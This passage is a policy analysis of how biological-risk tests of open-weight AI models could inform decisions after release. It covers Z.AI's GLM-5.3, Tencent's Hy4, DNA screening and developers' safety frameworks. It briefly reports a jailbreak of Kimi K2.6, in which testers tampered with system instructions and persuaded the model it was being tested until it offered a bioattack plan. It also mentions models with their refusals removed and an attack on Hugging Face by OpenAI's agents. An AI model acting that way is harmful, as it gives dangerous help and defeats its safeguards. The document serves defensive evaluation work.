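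Saturation might be part of the explanation, since WMDP could no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. But the best score on BioLP-Bench was only 45 per cent, so that test was far from saturated. Limited computing power is another possible explanation. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), defines China's "compute scarcity" as limited access to leading chips for safety evaluation as well as for training and running models. A shortage of chips would hinder large agent tests much more than a test of a few hundred biology questions.

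### Other monitoring in China

Concordia AI, which wrote the underlying risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched version 2.0 of its own Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform on 19 July 2026. In August, its newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

That is a reason to look at the models more closely, but a general index cannot replace a biology score, and neither can CAISI's capability ratings.

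In February 2026, the China Academy of Information Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, also extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. Because of its government links, the academy might be able to obtain Chinese models before release, which CAISI cannot count on doing. Its tests would help outsiders judge biological risk only if they covered biology and the academy published results for named models.

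### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but postponed releasing the weights. According to Axios, it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would first spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its controls. Z.AI's stated concern was hacking rather than biology, and it planned to do the work itself.

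The delay was still a real change from GLM-5.2's release two months earlier. Z.AI identified a dangerous capability and kept the weights private while it could still act on the finding.

Outsiders cannot tell from a delay how the tests went. Z.AI could have found no problem, found one and fixed it, or found one and decided to accept it, and it might have released the weights on the same day in each case. To know which happened, an outsider would need to know which tests Z.AI ran, what result would have stopped the release and how the model scored. For biology, the outside evidence comes from Reflection, which later included GLM-5.3 in its comparison of 13 open models.

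*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.AI achieved GLM-5.3's improvements in coding and agent work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 effectively tied with Kimi K3 on a general index of intelligence benchmarks.

Since that extra training focused on coding and agents, GLM-5.3's knowledge of biology may be close to its predecessor's. Its refusals are harder to predict, because fine-tuning can easily strengthen or weaken them.

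More worryingly, anyone could download GLM-5.2's weights from June, so outsiders could start from the same model that Z.AI developed into one it considered too risky to publish immediately. Few outsiders have Z.AI's data, staff or computing power, but a well-funded group could try to do in biology what Z.AI did in coding.

### Hy4's biology claim

Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The model has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* that the weights were available on four platforms, including Hugging Face.

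With the weights, Tencent published a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. It includes results on biosafety as well as cybersecurity. The company's main biology claim reached the press in several forms:

- Hy4's biological capability is considerably below the high-risk threshold that Tencent set for itself, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*.
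- Hy4 has substantial knowledge of biology but is weaker at designing open-ended experiments than some of the most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse*, which cites the Turkish news agency Anadolu.
- Hy4 cannot turn its basic knowledge into practical synthesis protocols, and its developers deliberately kept its biological skills within a safe limit, according to Inc. Russia.

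A comparison with leading models can show that Hy4 is weaker, but a weaker model may still be dangerous. To support the much stronger claim that Hy4 cannot write a practical protocol, Tencent would have to test whether the model's protocols are correct and complete. If the developers deliberately held back a skill, their method also matters, because further training can undo some restrictions.

Press accounts give neither the score that Tencent would treat as high risk nor the tests behind the claim, so readers cannot judge what "considerably below" means. The threshold might be answering questions as well as a virologist or guiding a novice through an entire project, and a model could reach the first without reaching the second.

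Tencent gave a fuller public account of its work on hacking. According to IT之家, the company trained Hy4 on defensive material, such as how to repair vulnerabilities, and removed data on exploiting them, reverse engineering and breaking into systems. Two of Tencent's own security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, then carried out an internal audit of the model and found no obvious offensive risk. IT之家 named no auditor for biology.

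### What an outside check of Hy4 could establish

Evaluators no longer need Tencent's permission to test the claim. They could give Hy4 the four knowledge tests that Reflection ran on 13 open models. All 13 models beat the expert reference on human pathogens. If Hy4 also beat it, that would show that Tencent's high-risk threshold is well above expert-level knowledge. Such a threshold could be defensible, since knowledge alone isn't enough to make a weapon, but Tencent would need to explain it.

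A second check would be to retrain Hy4, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and again measure its ability to design experiments. The fine-tuning resources Tencent supplies, which are useful to legitimate developers, would also make this check easier. If modest training removed the weakness in experiment design, the result for the released model would offer little reassurance.

Access to tools could also change the result. In its launch announcement, Tencent said that it had used Hy4 with supporting software called Hyra 2.0 to develop HyCell, a model that represents data from single cells. This shows that Hy4 can contribute to computational biology when it has suitable software, so a test without tools would miss part of what Hy4 can do. HyCell is a research tool, however, and is not evidence of weapons-related skill.

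Tencent released the weights of Hy4 preview on 28 August, according to TechNode, more than two months before it announced the safety results for the finished model. The preview has the same number of parameters. If the November tests had revealed a serious biological risk, Tencent could have withheld Hy4, but copies of a closely related model would have remained in circulation. The same problem arises for any developer that publishes previews but tests only the final version.

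### Why cyber restrictions came first

Tencent said it recognised potential safety risks from advanced cyber and biological capabilities and wanted a more responsible approach to training and release, according to the Reuters article *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (The Standard, 2026). The article also reports that Moonshot had limited the offensive cyber capabilities of its newest model in October. Moonshot's restriction, like Z.AI's delay, concerned hacking, and is not evidence that the company reduced or measured the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

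One reason for this order is that the harm from hacking is already visible. Reuters linked Hy4's release to a series of AI-driven cyberattacks around the world. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, described another, technical reason at a symposium in Hong Kong shortly after the launch. According to An ninh Thủ đô, he said that biological risks may be harder to control than cyber risks because legitimate and harmful uses are more difficult to separate. Tencent could remove instructions for exploiting software and keep those for repairing it, but removing everything useful for growing or modifying a virus would also remove much of what vaccine researchers need.

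Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that models' biological capabilities would soon be advanced enough to cause harm, and said that all companies releasing open models, in China or elsewhere, needed to take safety seriously. A paper by Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba, presented at the World Internet Conference, had described models' ability to design pathogens as a high risk to public health, Inc. Russia reported. In September, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had also flagged risks from the combination of AI and biology, along with loss of control.

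Yao still favours a mixture of open and closed models because, he argues, openness strengthens defenders. Inc. Russia gives the example of Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open model to fight off a cyberattack after safety restrictions on closed American models blocked its requests. The example is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable models in cybersecurity, where they can install a repair within hours. It applies less well to biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop, make and distribute than a software patch.

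Some Chinese companies already keep their strongest models closed. Liu and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3-max, which has more than a trillion parameters, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 as proprietary. Whatever their commercial reasons, both companies keep the controls that Tencent gave up for Hy4 on 20 November.

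## Which decisions the evidence can still change after release

Developers can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so an evaluation of Kimi K3 or Hy4 has practical value only if its results could change other decisions. Developers still choose what to release next, companies choose which models to host, and governments choose what to buy and what to restrict. DNA suppliers and health agencies can make a biological attack harder to carry out, and developers of closed models can change their safeguards.

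### When a result changes an action

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models give real uplift towards a biological weapon, so the chance that any one of them does is 10 per cent. A test flags 90 of the 100 dangerous models, but also 360 of the 900 harmless ones. It flags 450 models in total and passes 550, including the 10 dangerous ones it missed:

chance that a flagged model is dangerous = 90 ÷ 450 = 20 per cent

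chance that a passed model is dangerous = 10 ÷ 550 ≈ 2 per cent

Whether these changes matter depends on how likely the danger must be to justify an action. If a filter's drawbacks amount to 5 units of harm, and it prevents 100 units of expected harm when the model is dangerous, it is worth adding if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. The table uses this threshold and three others, all invented.

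| Action | Worth taking above | Before the test (10%) | After a flag (20%) | After a pass (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen DNA orders | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add a biology filter to a hosted copy | 5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay for a large human trial | 15% | No | Yes | No |
| Ban the model from a national market | 50% | No | No | No |

The test affects only the filter and the trial. DNA screening is worthwhile whatever the result, and no result justifies a ban.

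Filtering every model prevents 10 units of harm per model on average and costs 5, a net gain of 5. Filtering only the models flagged by the test prevents 9 units and costs 2.25, a net gain of 6.75. The test is therefore worth up to 1.75 units per model to the host.

If the test flagged every model, the chance would stay at 10 per cent and nobody would have a reason to change their decision. Beating the expert reference on human pathogens has this problem as a warning sign, because every model in Reflection's comparison did so.

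A weak test can still be useful as a first step. Suppose the human trial flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and only 5 per cent of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first test. If it also flags a model that the first test flagged, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 20 per cent to about 82 per cent, well above the threshold for a ban.

Biology tests of AI models have no known error rates, because nobody can safely confirm which models would help someone make a weapon. The thresholds for these tests are also matters of judgement. But before running a test, an evaluator can ask which results would change someone's decision, and whose, and skip the test if none would.

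### The developer's next release

The developer can still change its next model's training data, refusals and release date, or decide not to publish it. Evidence about the current model is relevant because successors often share much of its training. A high refusal rate in an unmodified copy should not reassure the developer much. High accuracy in a copy with its refusals removed, or a large improvement after modest retraining, would be a reason to delay the next release.

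Z.AI's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer will postpone a release over a dangerous capability, though the capability was hacking and Z.AI relied on its own assessment. Developers may not respond to outside findings. CBS News reported that Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend AI systems, had jailbroken Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 by interfering with its system instructions and convincing it that it was in a safe testing environment. The model then offered a plan for a biological attack, among other things. The process took a week. Moonshot did not respond to Mindgard's alert or to CBS News.

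Moonshot may have acted on the warning without saying so. The finding also concerned safeguards, and an offer to write an attack plan does not show that the plan would work. The finding gives Moonshot more reason to strengthen refusals in its next model than to withhold that model's weights.

### Hosting companies and download platforms

A hosting company decides whether to offer a model, to whom, and with what filter. These choices matter more for models as large as K3, because most people can use them only through a host. Agarwal found that Together served K3 without a filter, while Moonshot's own service seemed to block most biology questions.

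The most useful evidence for a host comes from testing its own service. The host needs to know how often the model it serves answers dangerous questions correctly, and how much legitimate biology a filter would block. If a filter stops most dangerous answers and few harmless ones, the host can justify using it even when real uplift is unlikely.

Download platforms distribute modified copies of models as well as the originals. A search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the term for models whose refusals have been removed, returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. The number of listings doesn't show how many of these copies are capable enough to worry about, or whether removing the refusals also damaged their knowledge, but testing the most downloaded copies of the strongest models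 would.

A platform could respond by removing its copy of a model or limiting it to verified users. Neither step would affect people who already have the file, and others could look for it elsewhere. Tencent's Hy4, for example, was available on four platforms the day it was released. If several platforms acted together, removal would mainly hinder people who lack the skill to make their own version.

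### Government purchasing and market access

A government can refuse to buy services based on a model whose developer has published no biological assessment. This would give developers a commercial reason to test earlier, though it would not directly hinder an attacker. Officials could apply the rule without knowing how dangerous the model is, because they would only need to check whether an adequate assessment exists.

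A ban on commercial use is a blunter measure. In July 2026, parts of the Trump administration were weighing restrictions on Chinese models, according to PPC Land. Dario Amodei opposed the idea in a post published by Anthropic, arguing that banning American businesses from using such models "does nothing to address this risk" of misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

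Biology scores are a poor argument for banning businesses from using a model for their own ordinary work. CAISI's finding that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were unusually easy to hijack is more relevant, because that weakness threatens the companies using the model. A ban that also covered hosting companies could make access harder for people without powerful hardware, although they could turn to foreign hosts.

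The European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by issuing fines, on 2 August 2026. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and offering a model for download can count as placing it on the market. Open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

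The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that doesn't comply. A worrying biology result from an outside tester could prompt such an evaluation. The Commission could press official download sites and European services to stop offering the model, but it could not recall private copies. A fine would also be hard to collect from a company with no business in Europe.

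### DNA orders and outbreak preparedness

Some defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses. In August 2026, RAND published a strategy with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. Steph Guerra's team called its report *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. She had previously led strategic partnerships at CAISI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes. In an interview with RAND, she described four lines of defence:

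- managing access to dangerous information, through model safeguards and vetted access
- keeping attackers from obtaining materials, especially DNA and RNA
- detecting misuse early, through real-time monitoring
- responding quickly and identifying the attacker, to deter an attack in the first place

Controls on materials and the ability to respond to an outbreak do not depend on a model's developer, so they become more important as open models improve. Guerra said that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state programme, though early detection and attribution might deter one.

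DNA-synthesis screening is the most concrete control on materials. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* (2025) illustrates why these checks matter with the case of two Canadian scientists who recreated the extinct horsepox virus in 2017 for about $100,000, using DNA fragments ordered from a commercial laboratory. They aimed to improve vaccines and cancer treatments, but horsepox is closely related to smallpox.

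CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned that screening relies too heavily on lists. The main American list contained 63 regulated agents and toxins, or about 150 with the export-controlled items added for international orders. A future AI tool might design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on these lists. CSIS considered this well beyond the most advanced systems of the time, but recommended that screeners also start assessing what a sequence does.

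Customers can also divide an order among suppliers so that no single company sees the whole sequence. Hopkins proposed that suppliers report suspicious orders to an independent database, whose operator could look for connections without showing one company's orders to another. She also supported the AI Action Plan's proposal that federally funded institutions use only suppliers with robust screening, backed by enforcement instead of voluntary promises. Suppliers that do not screen could still sell to customers without federal funding.

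Tests of open models can improve DNA screening. In Reflection's evaluation, K3 had the highest average score of 13 models at designing DNA sequences that local screening software would miss. Developers of screening software can download K3, run similar tests in private and fix the weaknesses they find. They do not need Moonshot's permission, and they can keep using the same version for as long as they like. DNA suppliers would need to test their own systems as well.

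Outbreak preparedness depends less on any single evaluation result. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) called for investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics, medical countermeasures and methods of tracing an attack to its source. Most of these would also help against natural outbreaks, so a government should not wait for a worrying score before funding them. A rise in scores across many models could still affect how much it spends and how soon. Guerra told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which suggests there is still time to prepare.

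### Safeguards on closed models

If a free model already gives the same dangerous help, a closed-model developer may ask whether its own restrictions still achieve much. In an April 2025 summary of changes to its safety framework, OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, establish that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

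Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and a rival's carelessness could give every developer a reason to lower its standards. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival limits this decline but does not prevent it, because the rival's safeguards may be very weak.

OpenAI's definition of dangerous capability offers some protection against this. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, newer open models cannot make an OpenAI model count as less capable, although they can affect which safeguards the company requires.

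The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. These stricter requirements followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, and they do not show how the company would respond to a rival's biology capabilities.

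Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, includes "competitor-contingent commitments", which apply when the company is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A rival that releases a model without safeguards could therefore keep those commitments from taking effect. According to Anthropic (2026), the company rewrote the policy in February and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May.

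The rewritten policy also requires regular risk reports. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these should disclose the absolute risk from Anthropic's models even when rivals' models make the marginal risk small. Readers could then see whether the danger shared across models is rising, which comparisons between models can hide. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

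Anthropic has kept some restrictions despite the open alternatives. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company did not offer the general public protein design and other research biology in its most capable model. To justify relaxing such a restriction, a developer would need to compare its model, with filters off, against an open model with its refusals removed, on the same difficult tasks. If the two were equally useful to an attacker, the restriction might mainly be hindering biologists.

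### The dispute over late tests

Supporters of evaluations after release see them as a warning and as evidence for testing earlier. A bad result shows what the developer could have learned before releasing the weights. Amodei wants mandatory tests for biological, cyber and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker models. He argues that testing should determine whether open models carry extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

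Many technology companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July and more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

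The letter's signatories argued that openness lets many people find weaknesses and build safeguards, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They also supported evaluation, including "rigorous benchmarking" and investment in shared evaluation tools. Cisco, which had published the jailbreak results for R1, signed the letter. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models, just as Anthropic has one in closed models.

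The main disagreement is over how much evidence should come before a restriction. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature limits. That standard can work for many software flaws, which companies can repair after discovering them, but it is much harder to defend for a pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm could be a catastrophe. The letter does not discuss biology, but Amodei fears that an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence would take years.

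Biosecurity specialists mostly favour combining testing with controls elsewhere. Hopkins supports a system of independent evaluators as well as CAISI's own tests. CSIS called for more funding for CAISI's biosecurity work. Guerra describes open-weight models as "a central part of the AI ecosystem" and prefers managed access to biological research tools and data over blanket bans.

Late tests can also do harm, and false reassurance is the most serious danger. In the invented example, suppose the evaluator tests only an unmodified model and the refusals hide so much that the test catches 50 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 90. It still flags 360 harmless ones. The chance that a passed model is dangerous is now:

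50 ÷ (50 + 540) ≈ 8.5 per cent

The weaker test leaves the chance barely below the original 10 per cent. Because that is still above the 5 per cent threshold, a host that removed its filter after this test would be making a mistake, even though a press release could describe both tests as a pass.

Published refusal rates could help attackers find models with weak safeguards, but only a little, because anyone can discover within minutes whether a model answers a question. Detailed accuracy scores are more sensitive because they could save an attacker the work of finding out which model gives correct advice on a particular step. Evaluators can publish overall scores and share the details privately with developers and governments.

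Critics also suspect that national rivalry shapes concern about Chinese models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that Anthropic's case against powerful AI in Chinese hands may be correct as American policy, "but it is not a safety argument". The policy paper *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) opens its discussion of biosecurity with the Chinese Communist Party's role in distributing open models. As Amodei also points out, a model's country of origin makes little difference to someone misusing a private copy. Evaluators can answer the suspicion by giving American and Chinese models the same tests, as Reflection did.

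The suspicion matters in practice even when the results are accurate. Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would work only if it were global, which would require the Chinese government's cooperation. He thinks cooperation is possible on biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them. American officials make cooperation harder when they present a safety evaluation as proof of American dominance, as Howard Lutnick did with CAISI's report on DeepSeek.
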